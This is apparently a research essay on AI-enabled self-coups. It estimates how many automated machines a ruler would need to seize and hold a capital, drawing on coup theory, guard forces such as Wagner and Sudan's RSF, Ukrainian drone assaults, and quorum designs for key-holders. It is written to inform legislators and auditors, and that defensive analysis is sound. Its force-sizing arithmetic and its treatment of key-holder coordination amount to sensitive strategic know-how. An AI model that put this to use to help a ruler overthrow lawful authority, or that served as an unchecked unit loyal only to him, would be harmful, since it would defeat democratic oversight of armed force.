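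This is strong evidence against judging a coup by the size of the forces, because the larger force lost without a battle. It is weaker evidence that soldiers care only about who will win. Some may have been unwilling to attack a parliament and the people around it even if they were sure of victory. Many of the soldiers sent to the National Assembly in Seoul seem to have had the same reluctance. The plotters could not tell whether their soldiers doubted they would win or objected to the attack, but either would have stopped it.

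With an unchecked unit, the plotters could have been sure that the machines would carry out the order, but they would still have had to deal with the rest of the army and the public afterwards.

### When a claim of victory failed

Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out too much. Seven of Singh's eight cases come from one country, and his data begin in 1950, after the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. Orbach's own examples suggest that a claim of victory works only if it fits what officers already believe about who may rule.

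In February 1936 a group of junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several leaders and occupied much of the area. The army's senior officers disagreed about how to respond, and some undecided officers seemed to be moving towards the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Officers regarded his word as final, so even those who sympathised with the rebels could no longer support them. Every officer knew from the order what the others would do, which fits a coordination game, but only because they shared a belief in the emperor's authority.

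The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Many found this believable at first, but not after they learned that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed soldiers would not follow the plotters while he lived.

In Turkey in 2016, the plotters announced their success on a captured television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Rabinowitz finds a similar problem in one of Singh's own cases, the 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters controlled the news and confused senior officers, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. She concludes that loyalty mattered more than the plotters' message.

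Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup breaks completely with what people regard as legitimate. In the second kind of country, A in the two-commander game starts with a much lower estimate that B will join, and a few soldiers on the radio may not raise it anywhere near 60 per cent. This could be another reason why very small coups have succeeded mainly in states that had already had several.

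### Capozza's model

Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026) discounts numbers even more than Singh does. It models a coup as a coordination problem within the elite, where the people who matter get their weight from arms, command and proximity. Numbers have "zero marginal product" in this model, so adding people does not by itself improve a coup's chances.

He also argues that the success rate of coups measures how much risk plotters will accept, not how weak governments are. Plotters wait until their prospects justify the danger and then act at once. In the simplest version, they act when their chance of success reaches k/(b + k), the same threshold as before. If they fear failure as much as they value success, they will act when that chance reaches 50 per cent, and about half of attempts will succeed.

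The same reasoning suggests that generals might succeed more often partly because they wait for better odds, and not only because others believe them more readily. If insiders act as soon as their chance of success reaches 76.4 per cent, they must regard failure as about 3.2 times as bad as success is good. For outsiders who act at 29 per cent, the ratio is about 0.4. These ratios are plausible, because a defence minister already has a great deal to lose and a captain has much more to gain.

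If an unchecked unit made a government much easier to overthrow, plotters would act more often and under less favourable conditions than before. The danger to the government could therefore grow while their success rate stayed at one half, so legislators can't judge the danger by the success rate alone.

Capozza says the success rate of coups barely changes even when attempts become much rarer. Baker and colleagues also describe success rates as comparatively stable while attempts declined, but Pew Research Center (2017) reported that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far that decade had succeeded. If the true chance were one half, a result as low as 6 in 24 would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. That figure may still overstate the evidence against a stable rate, since anyone who searches seventy years of coups for a stretch with unusually few successes is likely to find one.

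His claim that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often matches the figures from Albrecht and colleagues only if senior insiders have less firepower than colonels. They do if firepower means the troops a person leads directly, but they probably have more if it includes everyone who will obey their orders, which is Sutton's objection again.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) offers some support for proximity, because it found that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. Part of that link may run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can reach the leader more easily.

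The assumption that numbers matter little is the one that most needs limits. It fits Turkey, where a coup attempt with more than 8,000 participants failed, and Dahomey, where one with 60 succeeded. It does not fit Gabon, where 150 soldiers held the capital until about 600 French troops attacked them. Additional people may add little while everyone is still choosing a side, but they matter once the two sides fight.

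A ruler in office already has command and proximity, but he may lack armed people who will obey an illegal order. An unchecked automated unit would give him armed force without needing their obedience. If Capozza is right, the first machines would matter a great deal to such a ruler and the later ones much less, at least until someone fights back.

### What automation changes

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, finds Singh's account fairly convincing and applies it to automated forces in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He argues that a tenth of an army can win if the rest do not know how their colleagues feel and nobody openly objects. For machines, he thinks it would be enough if 10 per cent were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis.

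An arsenal that needs authorization is designed to do nothing without it. The ruler's 300 machines are about 3 per cent of the total, well below Davidson's 10 per cent, but their small share matters little if none of the others move.

A force that is certain to obey also needs no extra members to allow for refusals. A plotter who needs 100 willing soldiers and expects a third to hold back has to send 150. With machines, he can send 100, plus enough to cover any he expects to break down.

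But machines cannot change sides, so the plotter loses a kind of help that many past coups relied on. In Ghana in 1981, eight men began a coup that a garrison finished. Eight machines in the same camp would not have brought over any gated machines. A force that starts with 300 machines cannot grow overnight unless the ruler gains control of more through the key-holders or wins over human forces.

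Human soldiers may still stand aside if they think nothing can stop the 300 machines, for the same reasons as the officers in Ghana. But Singh's officers told him they held back partly to avoid sacrificing their soldiers or firing on men from their own army. Soldiers who shoot at a machine do not kill a comrade, and a commander who sends gated machines against it risks none of his own troops' lives. Some of the restraint that kept past coups short and bloodless would therefore disappear on both sides.

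The comparison with a battle becomes more useful as the number of human soldiers falls. Once machines have orders to fight each other, their numbers and quality matter, and expecting to lose won't make either side give up. Beliefs still matter before that point, because people decide whether the machines that need authorization receive any orders.

### The contest moves to the key-holders

With a human army, a plotter has to influence the expectations of hundreds or thousands of officers, while with a gated arsenal he may need to influence only a few key-holders. No known coup has tested how key-holders behave, so any account of them is an inference from how officers have behaved.

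With a quorum of five out of seven, a key-holder who approves the use of the arsenal against the ruler achieves something only if four others approve too. If they do not, the ruler may win and punish him. Suppose he values a successful defence at 2, a failed one at -3, and not acting at 0. He will approve only if he thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that four others will too. Seven people who all oppose the ruler could therefore leave the arsenal idle because each is waiting to see what the others do.

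A small group can learn what its members want more easily than an army can. Davidson says on AXRP that soldiers cannot safely meet and ask one another whether they want the new leader, so they may accept someone most of them dislike. Seven officials can find this out in one conversation if they can reach one another and speak freely. If all seven say they will approve, and believe each other, the plotter can no longer rely on their uncertainty.

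The small number of key-holders is also a weakness. A ruler who wants to frighten or bribe an officer corps has to deal with many people, most of whom he does not know. The key-holders are a few officials whose positions he knows, and he may have appointed some of them. Individual mistakes also matter more with so few people, since one key-holder's error can determine whether 10,000 machines respond, while one officer's rarely decides a coup.

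Some of this depends on the design of the system. If nobody can see who has approved until the quorum is complete, a key-holder risks less by approving first. In the example, reducing his loss from 3 to 1 lowers the chance of success he needs before approving from 60 to 33 per cent. The same secrecy would protect a key-holder who approved the ruler's unlawful request, so an independent body would have to be able to examine the record later. The Japanese case suggests that a court or legislature whose authority all the key-holders accept could also help by declaring an order unlawful, because each key-holder would then know that the others had heard the declaration.

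Fear of the likely winner can attract supporters or drive them away. In Capozza's model the winners purge the losers, so undecided people act early instead of waiting for others to take the risk. A reputation for savagery helps a ruler up to a point, but people see no reason to join someone whose victory they expect to be terrible for them too. Machines could bring a ruler to that point sooner. A ruler who depends on soldiers has to keep enough of his supporters content to stay in power. Once a ruler controls the gated arsenal, he needs the key-holders much less, so they have less reason to trust his promise to reward them.

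### Smaller for taking power, perhaps larger for keeping it

Guaranteed obedience most clearly reduces the size of the force needed when the aim is to seize the seat of government. Past plotters with that aim mostly needed other forces to do nothing, and an automated arsenal that requires authorization does nothing until a quorum approves. An unchecked automated unit could be smaller than a human force for the same task because it doesn't have to be large enough to make up for soldiers who refuse.

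To hold power for the next few weeks, however, past plotters often needed active help. The 60 paratroopers in Dahomey had an army whose chief of staff was prepared to become head of state. Machines would not bring such an army with them, so if the gated arsenal stayed idle and human soldiers refused to cooperate, the ruler would need enough machines to do the work of the soldiers who changed sides in earlier coups. Holding power could then take several times as many machines as the number of people who began a comparable coup.

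The effect of a small automated unit depends largely on how many human soldiers the state still has. In a mostly human army, 300 obedient machines could prompt other soldiers to join the side they expect to win, as a few hundred soldiers once did, without the risk that the machines would hesitate. In a mostly automated force, few people are left to switch sides, so the ruler has to win over the key-holders, keep them from acting, or build a larger unit.

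## What guard forces outside the army's command have done

Many rulers have kept presidential guards, militias or heavily armed police who take orders from the ruler's office or the interior ministry instead of the army. These forces are the nearest precedent for an unchecked force alongside one that needs authorization. An order to a guard passes through only a few people, whom the ruler usually chose for their loyalty. Political scientists call this arrangement counterbalancing and have mostly studied it as a defence against coups by the army, so only some of their findings apply to a ruler who uses his guard to attack in a self-coup.

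### How large a guard has to be

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stopped their armies from overthrowing them. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of the attempts succeeded. Syria had been one of the most coup-prone countries in the world, but Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and still held it when Quinlivan wrote.

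Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and he found the same five in all three countries. The rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their tribe or sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and they paid for all of this.

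In Quinlivan's view, the second army has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight disloyal troops near the places the regime depends on, but it doesn't have to match the regular army or be able to beat it in a civil war. He adds that it needs the same kind of equipment as the regular army, so that officers considering a coup will take it into account.

By his figures for the late 1990s, Saudi Arabia's National Guard had eight brigades to the army's nine. Iraq had six Republican Guard divisions and six brigades of other special troops alongside 18 regular divisions, and Syria had two special divisions alongside nine regular ones. In Iran, according to INSS, an Israeli research institute, the Revolutionary Guard had 125,000 members and the regular army 400,000. These forces were between about a fifth and nine-tenths as large as the armies they balanced. The ruler's 300 machines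 equal only 3 per cent of the gated arsenal.

But a smaller guard might also have worked. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single enlarged brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980, and it grew to about seven brigades by 1986. Iraq also had the Popular Army, a party militia that may have reached 650,000 members during the war. Its members had little training and few heavy weapons, and they often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. Saddam Hussein relied on the Guard to stop a coup, even though the militia was far larger.

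### Erica De Bruin's evidence

Quinlivan chose three governments that had survived, so his study can't show whether their guards were the reason. De Bruin (2021) writes in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies had this weakness. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset that also covers governments that fell. In the article that introduced the dataset, De Bruin (2021) explains that it contains 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, and records who commanded each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed.

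De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed. She wrote in Good Authority that attempts fail at nearly twice the rate when the regime has three or more security forces as when its forces are less divided. If, for example, 35 per cent of attempts failed when forces were less divided, nearly 70 per cent would fail when there were three or more, and the plotters' chance of success would fall from 65 per cent to a little over 30.

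Such a comparison cannot rule out that other differences between the regimes explain the result. De Bruin checked whether the army's strength might explain it and found that strength was only weakly related to either coup success or counterbalancing, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, who reviewed her 2020 book, asked whether the result for coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing.

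De Bruin also studied sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, to learn why attempts fail. One possible reason is that plotters find it hard to recruit across forces whose leaders rarely meet. The other is that members of a guard resist, even if they don't care for the ruler, because a new government may disband them or put them under the army. De Bruin found much more evidence for the second reason.

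Mehrl and Choulis (2021), in *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, emphasize the first reason, citing earlier research in which counterbalancing works because the forces are separate and cannot coordinate, whether or not the guard is loyal. Sixteen cases are too few to settle this, and both reasons may have mattered in the same coup. The difference is important for machines, which can be under separate command but have no careers to protect.

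### When a guard makes a ruler less safe

Counterbalancing does not seem to make coup attempts rarer. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She acknowledges that the causation may be reversed, because a ruler who expects a coup has a reason to create a guard. With the illustrative figures above, attempts would have to become about twice as frequent before the extra forces made a ruler more likely to lose office.

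Ghana's 1966 coup, which 500 soldiers began, was partly a response to counterbalancing. President Nkrumah had expanded his presidential guard and wanted a new militia. De Bruin (2020) writes that army officers resented the money and recruits going to these forces and feared that Nkrumah meant to abolish the army. After the coup, the police commissioner complained that Nkrumah had given the guard modern weapons "while the national army was neglected".

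The risk of a coup attempt may depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. In De Bruin's data, new militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Ghana doesn't contradict this, since Nkrumah was planning a militia as well as a larger guard.

Guards can also weaken a ruler during mass protests. De Bruin writes in Good Authority that soldiers are then more likely to defect or stay out, partly because the ruler has spent money on other forces. In Tunisia in 2010–11, army officers would not use force against civilians to keep President Ben Ali in power, and the police could not keep him there alone.

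The most serious danger is civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom escalate to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes escalation more likely. She compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that became a civil war.

Her findings concern traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and she does not claim that they cover self-coups. They therefore cannot be used to estimate the odds that a president would succeed if he sent his own guard against a legislature. They do suggest that an attempt to seize power is less likely to succeed when another armed force has a reason to resist it. In a self-coup, that force would be the army, or the gated arsenal if the key-holders release it.

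### Burkina Faso, Russia and Sudan

De Bruin's data end in 2010. In three later cases, a force outside the army's normal command fought the state that had built or paid for it.

Burkina Faso's Regiment of Presidential Security had about 1,300 soldiers in 2015, while the armed forces had roughly 11,000. The regiment belonged to the army on paper but in practice served the presidency. On 14 September an official commission recommended disbanding it. Two days later its soldiers burst into a cabinet meeting and detained the interim president, Michel Kafando, and the prime minister. General Gilbert Diendéré, long the regiment's most powerful officer, took over as head of state.

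The regular army did not intervene for several days, while crowds protested and the guards killed at least ten people. On 21 September army commanders sent columns from provincial garrisons to the capital to disarm the regiment. They promised to protect guards who laid down their weapons, along with their families. The two sides agreed not to fight, and Kafando returned to office on 23 September, a week after his arrest. The government then dissolved the regiment, but some of its soldiers held out until the army attacked their camp on 29 September.

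Wagner was a private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine with state funding. In June 2023 the defence ministry told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which threatened the independence of their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. He began a mutiny on the night of 23 June. His men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow.

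Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, but British intelligence reportedly estimated 8,000. Russia's armed forces had an authorised strength of 1.15 million, so Wagner's force was between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent of that size. President Putin called the mutiny treason and said he had given orders to stop it. Russian aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot several of them down, but few ground troops got in its way. On the evening of 24 June, Prigozhin ordered his men to turn back under a deal the president of Belarus had mediated. The column never met the forces preparing to defend Moscow, so nobody knows whether it could have taken any part of the city.

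Sudan's Rapid Support Forces were a much larger counterweight. President Omar al-Bashir's government formed them in 2013, largely from militias that had fought for it in Darfur. In 2019 their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the army in removing Bashir. The army and the Rapid Support Forces later disagreed about how quickly to merge and who would command the combined force. The army wanted the merger finished within about two years, and Dagalo wanted it to take about ten.

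Fighting began in the capital, Khartoum, on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. Common estimates put Dagalo's force at about 100,000 fighters and the army at between 100,000 and 200,000. Within days, the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordered the Rapid Support Forces to dissolve, but they kept fighting. The army took almost two years to recapture Khartoum. In October 2025, Dagalo's forces captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.

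| Force | Size relative to the armed forces | Decisive orders | What the army did | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential guard, Burkina Faso, 2015 | About 12% | Army commanders sent troops to the capital | Waited, then surrounded the guard | 7 days to the president's return |
| Wagner, Russia, 2023 | 0.7–2.2% | Prigozhin turned his column back | Attacked from the air; few ground troops resisted | About 1 day |
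| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan, from 2023 | About 50–100% | Dagalo and Burhan both chose to fight | Fought a civil war | No settlement after 900 days |

The estimates are rough, and three cases can't establish a rule about relative size. In Burkina Faso, the guard was large enough to capture the government but too small to face the army once the army moved against it. Wagner had a far smaller share of its country's forces and might have faced the same difficulty had it continued. The Rapid Support Forces were too large for the army to defeat quickly. A legislature should therefore worry about a large unchecked unit even if it is too small to win, because it may be large enough to fight a long war.

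### The battalion Abu Dhabi hired

Abu Dhabi tried to get a more obedient force by hiring foreigners. Mark Mazzetti and Emily B. Hager reported in *The New York Times* in May 2011 that the emirate's crown prince had hired Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, to build a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers for $529 million. Their sources included former employees of the project, American officials and company documents. The battalion was to carry out special operations, protect pipelines and tall buildings from terrorists, and put down internal revolts. It could also be used against unrest in foreign labourers' camps or pro-democracy protests.

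The recruits included Colombians and South Africans. According to the newspaper, Prince had a rule against hiring Muslims because he did not trust them to kill other Muslims. Sympathy for local people would not limit what a machine did, so a ruler could get the same result without recruiting abroad.

The contract came to about $660,000 for each planned soldier. The United Arab Emirates, of which Abu Dhabi is the largest member, had about 51,000 people in its armed forces, so 800 soldiers equalled about 1.6 per cent of that number. That share is close to Wagner's and about half the share for the 300 machines. There is no public evidence that the battalion ever fought a revolt in the Emirates, so its size shows what the planners thought worth paying for but does not prove that 800 soldiers would have been enough.

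### What carries over to machines

The guards in Burkina Faso could detain the president and prime minister because they worked beside them and most of the army was elsewhere. The ruler's 300 machines already guard ministries, so they would have a similar advantage in a first seizure, even though they are a smaller share of the total force than the guards were.

Automated forces can also be under separate command. If neither the ruler nor the key-holders can give orders to the other's machines, each side can use its own force against the other. This protects the state if the unchecked unit attacks and the key-holders release the gated arsenal in time. It also makes a longer war possible if the two forces are close in strength. Machines would not tire, though they would still need supplies and repairs.

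De Bruin's main explanation for why coups fail is that guards resist because their members expect to lose their jobs or their safety under a new ruler. Machines have no such fear, so the motive to resist would have to come from the key-holders. If they would lose their positions after a successful self-coup, they have much the same reason to resist as the guards in her cases, though that reason is weaker if they believe the ruler's promise to keep them in office.

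The army in Burkina Faso could also move as soon as its commanders decided to, while an arsenal that needs authorization could not be used until a quorum approved.

The backlash against new guards may weaken as machines replace soldiers. Nkrumah's officers noticed that he was spending money on a rival force, and they removed him. Machines that need authorization would not resent the purchase of an unchecked unit. Human officers still might, especially if the machines threatened their jobs, but there would be fewer of them to act on that resentment. A ruler could then build a second force with less risk than Nkrumah faced. The legislature could also no longer count on officers' complaints to warn it.

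Human guards can also bargain. Soldiers in the Burkinabe regiment had families to think about, and the army's offer of protection let them back down safely. Guards could also turn against their ruler over pay, as soldiers from the same regiment did in 2011 when they mutinied over unpaid allowances. Nobody can make such an offer to a machine, so any bargain would have to be with the ruler or the people who operate and maintain his unit. The Wagner mutiny ended when its leader accepted a deal, and a single person could likewise stop an unchecked automated unit by accepting one.

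Guards have often been a danger to the rulers who created them, and Bashir lost power partly because Dagalo turned against him. Replacing guards with machines would not remove this danger if a technician or supplier could change whom the machines obey. The ruler would have fewer people to fear than Bashir did, but they could take the whole unit from him at once.

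## How many machines replace a given number of soldiers

The comparisons so far have counted one machine as one soldier, which is probably wrong. Each of the 60 paratroopers in Dahomey could watch a street, guard a door, search a room or arrest a minister, and an officer could move him from one job to the next with a few words. A machine may do one of these jobs better than a soldier and be unable to do another. Machines also spend part of the day charging or under repair, and some will break down or come under attack.

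Headcounts from past coups leave out mechanics and supply clerks, but machines need people to maintain, supply and often steer them. A conversion from soldiers to machines therefore has to give both the number of machines required for the task and the number of people required to support and operate them.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024, the 13th Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, sending machines instead of infantry in the first wave. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which draws on interviews with the brigade's officers, reports that some ground robots carried machine guns and others carried explosives, while drones overhead watched, dropped munitions or flew into targets.

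Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, counting pilots, planners, supply staff and other support, and they launched around 30 drones. Each drone had its own operator. The brigade rehearsed three times and moved the drones into place 48 hours before the attack, which took one or two hours.

On those figures, the assault needed up to three people for every machine. But the number of machines is uncertain. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer said he could not disclose the number and would only say "several dozen". If there were 60, the assault needed more than one but fewer than two people per machine.

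The machines worked as their operators intended that day. A robot with a machine-gun turret reached its position and fired, and another carrying explosives destroyed part of the fortifications. Mud and rough ground hindered the robots more than the Russians did. One robot got stuck, and the one with the turret bogged down on its way back.

Soldiers then had to hold the ground. An officer told The Counteroffensive that infantry moved in and secured the position right after the ground robots finished. The magazine Palladium reports instead that the machines themselves set up a defensive perimeter, but the participants' account is the better evidence on this point. Even that account comes from one side. When the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) first reported the attack, its only source was the brigade's spokesperson, who gave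 no date and did not identify the Russian positions.

Lyptsi shows that machines could take over the most dangerous part of an assault by late 2024, but not that they reduced the number of people who had to cooperate. This hardly mattered to Ukraine, which aimed to save soldiers' lives. But a ruler planning a self-coup wants to depend on fewer people, and a force of 30 machines that needs the help of nearly 100 willing people does little to achieve that.

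### Ground robots and their operators in 2026

Ukraine's use of ground robots has since grown quickly, from 7,511 completed missions in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs, but robots also evacuated casualties, laid and cleared mines, and carried out attacks. 24tv.ua's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026) mentions a recent assault near Lyman with 28 ground robots.

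The monthly total is a poor measure of how much each robot is used. Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reported that Ukraine had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026 by late August. Some of those will not have arrived by October, and the Russians will have destroyed others. But even if only 7,000 were in service that month, they averaged fewer than five recorded missions each. A robot that makes one supply run a week is used far less than one that guards a door all night.

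Targeting has become partly automatic. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (March 2026) gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. Drones of this kind, however, have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled pilots.

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) found in August that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot, and in many cases a crew. But Palladium reports that both sides in Ukraine have fielded fully autonomous drones, which have killed people. Both could be true if they define autonomy differently. A drone may pick its own target in the air while someone on the ground still prepares it, launches it and decides where to send it.

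Better software can greatly reduce the number of machines a task needs. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This cuts the number of drones launched for each one that arrives from between five and ten to fewer than two. The drones' precision on arrival remained low, so useful results probably improved by less. Still, any fixed ratio of machines to soldiers may be out of date within a year or two.

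The number of people per machine has fallen more slowly. In principle one person could direct a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. Steckler calls the technology immature, and in January 2026 the head of one drone autonomy company described the state of swarming as "overstated". Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which suggests that one pilot could not yet run dozens of machines. Early in 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for drone swarms that obey spoken commands, according to Transformer.

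Waymo's driverless taxis may be a better guide than the front line to how a ruler would use machines in his own capital. The cars drive themselves on roads Waymo has already mapped, and Steckler notes that remote staff instruct a car when it meets something difficult. One person can help many cars if each rarely needs it. Machines guarding ministries would also work in a small, familiar area with good communications. Unlike taxi passengers, however, people facing a coup would not want the machines to succeed.

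### Six jobs a soldier does

Soldiers in a coup have to observe, threaten, strike, guard and search buildings, and arrest people. By late 2026, fielded machines were much better at some of these tasks than others.

| Function | What fielded machines could do | Where a person still had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Watch an area for hours in relays; detect common types of equipment and people | Working out what an unusual scene means |
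| Threatening | Frighten people by arriving armed | Making demands and judging whether people have met them |
| Striking | Complete an attack on a selected target | Selecting the target, and usually steering |
| Guarding a building | Watch an approach and fire on command | Deciding who may enter; recharging and reloading |
| Searching | Send video from places soldiers would rather not enter | Opening locked rooms, checking identities, recognising the person sought |
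| Arresting | No established role | Restraining and moving someone who refuses to go |

The attack at Lyptsi is some evidence that machines can threaten people. Ukrainian soldiers said that intercepted Russian messages showed panic among troops attacked by machines with no people in sight. But part of that effect came from surprise, which wears off, and those machines were firing. A robot that only stands in a doorway may frighten people much less once they notice that it does nothing.

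Searching and arresting people depend on judgments that machines on small platforms make badly. Software can detect a person fairly reliably, but telling a combatant from a civilian takes more sophisticated models. Steckler finds that models able to reason about what they see are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Neither the Khartiia soldiers nor the Kyiv Independent lists searches or arrests among the tasks ground robots do. That omission is consistent with the technical limits, but it is weak evidence because soldiers at the front rarely arrest anyone.

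President Yoon's self-coup in South Korea depended on soldiers doing these jobs. Machines that could watch, threaten and shoot would not have held back as the soldiers did, but they could not have carried any legislators out either. If the legislators had stayed in their seats, Yoon would have had to choose between killing them and letting them vote. Some rulers would kill them, but for a ruler who needs his seizure of power to look lawful, even a few police would be more useful than a unit that cannot arrest anyone.

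Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats new powers to see what people are doing, but "seeing is not enforcing", and the enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey.

### Jamming, endurance and supply

Most drones depend on a radio link to their pilot, and jamming can cut it. Both armies in Ukraine have responded by connecting some drones to their pilots with thin fibre-optic cables. This solves the problem but reduces the drones' range and mobility. A machine that makes its own decisions would need the link less, but it would have to carry computers that add weight and use power. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on small onboard devices than in the laboratory. He expects large, expensive aircraft to overcome this soon and small, cheap drones to take longer. Rain, dust and smoke also make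 it harder to navigate by camera.

Supply is a more ordinary difficulty. Steckler quotes a defence company's representative who said that the catapults used to launch larger drones in Ukraine reliably break after about twenty launches. Armies that use many drones also need a system for tracking, storing and moving batteries and other parts, and the US military does not yet have one. Chinese companies hold over 80 per cent of the global drone market, and the United States relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then.

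These problems limit armies that want hundreds of thousands of machines, but they should reassure a legislature much less about a unit of 300 machines, since even a programme that missed its target delivered that many. A unit in the capital can charge its batteries from the mains and use a workshop a few streets away, and its owner can buy spare parts years in advance. Jamming and losses would matter if other armed forces resisted. Until then, the main limits on such a unit are the jobs its machines cannot do and the number of people needed to run them.

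### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a ruler wants to hold 150 posts in the capital, each of which needs one machine day and night. Each machine is available a third of the time and spends the rest charging, under repair or travelling. He therefore needs three machines per post, or 450 in total, before allowing for losses. If he has only 300, he can cover 100 posts.

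A machine that is available a third of the time replaces one soldier, because a soldier who works an eight-hour shift every day is available just as much. At that level, the ruler gains no advantage from machines not needing sleep. A machine that is available two-thirds of the time replaces two soldiers.

Next, suppose some posts involve searches or arrests and only people can fill them. The ruler needs three people for each of these posts, one per shift. The table shows how the totals change.

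| Posts only people can fill | Machines, available 25% of the time | Machines, 33% | Machines, 50% | Machines, 67% | People at posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 450 | 300 | 225 | 0 |
| 50 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 75 | 300 |

Better availability reduces the number of machines needed, but not the number of people in the last column. With 50 posts that only people can fill, the ruler needs 150 people who will obey illegal orders, whether he owns 400 machines or 150. He can reduce that number only by getting machines that do more kinds of work or by giving up the searches and arrests.

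Losses again raise the number of machines needed. If the ruler starts with 450 machines and loses 2 per cent of those remaining each day, without repairs or replacements, about 368 are left after ten days, enough for 122 posts. To have 450 left after ten days, the ruler would have to start with about 551.

A short operation needs far fewer machines. Before a seizure that lasts a few hours, the ruler can charge and repair every machine. If 90 per cent then work, 167 machines are enough to fill 150 posts, compared with 450 for round-the-clock duty. A ruler could therefore have more than enough machines to seize the buildings but too few to hold them for a week, even if nobody fights back.

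The ruler also needs people to operate the machines. If every machine at a post needs its own operator, as at Lyptsi, 150 operators must be on duty at once, or 450 over three shifts. That is as many people as the soldiers the 450 machines replaced. If one person can direct ten machines, he needs 45 operators over the three shifts, and if one person can direct fifty, he needs nine. At one mechanic for every twenty machines, he would also need about 23 mechanics.

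For an auditor, the number of machines one person can direct is therefore as important as the number in the inventory. Going from one machine per person to ten would remove about nine-tenths of the operators who could refuse an order, without changing the inventory.

### Dependence on the engineers

Even nine operators and 23 mechanics could stop the unit, and so could the engineers who write and update its software. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that automation leaves a ruler dependent on such people. They write about a dictatorship's whole apparatus, including censors, police and intelligence analysts, but the argument also applies to an armed unit.

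Dictators have often preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, because the most capable ones are also the most dangerous. A ruler might try to escape this problem by using AI to watch his subordinates more closely or to replace them, but he would then rely on the people who build, maintain and retrain the systems. This group is smaller than the one he relied on before, and harder to supervise because its work is too technical for him to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call its members digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned or replaced them.

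Engineers could resist a ruler without openly rebelling, by letting a warning arrive a few hours late or leaving a fault unrepaired. The ruler and his aides might be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary breakdown. Russia's government has behaved as if such people are hard to replace. When technology workers began leaving the country in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. A ruler who rents his AI from abroad also depends on foreigners. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

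More capable AI might remove this dependence too. Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders could eventually replace all human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. AI that can do the work of a soldier and a censor may also be able to do the work of the engineer who maintains it. One system could check another's code and report suspicious changes to the ruler in language he understands.

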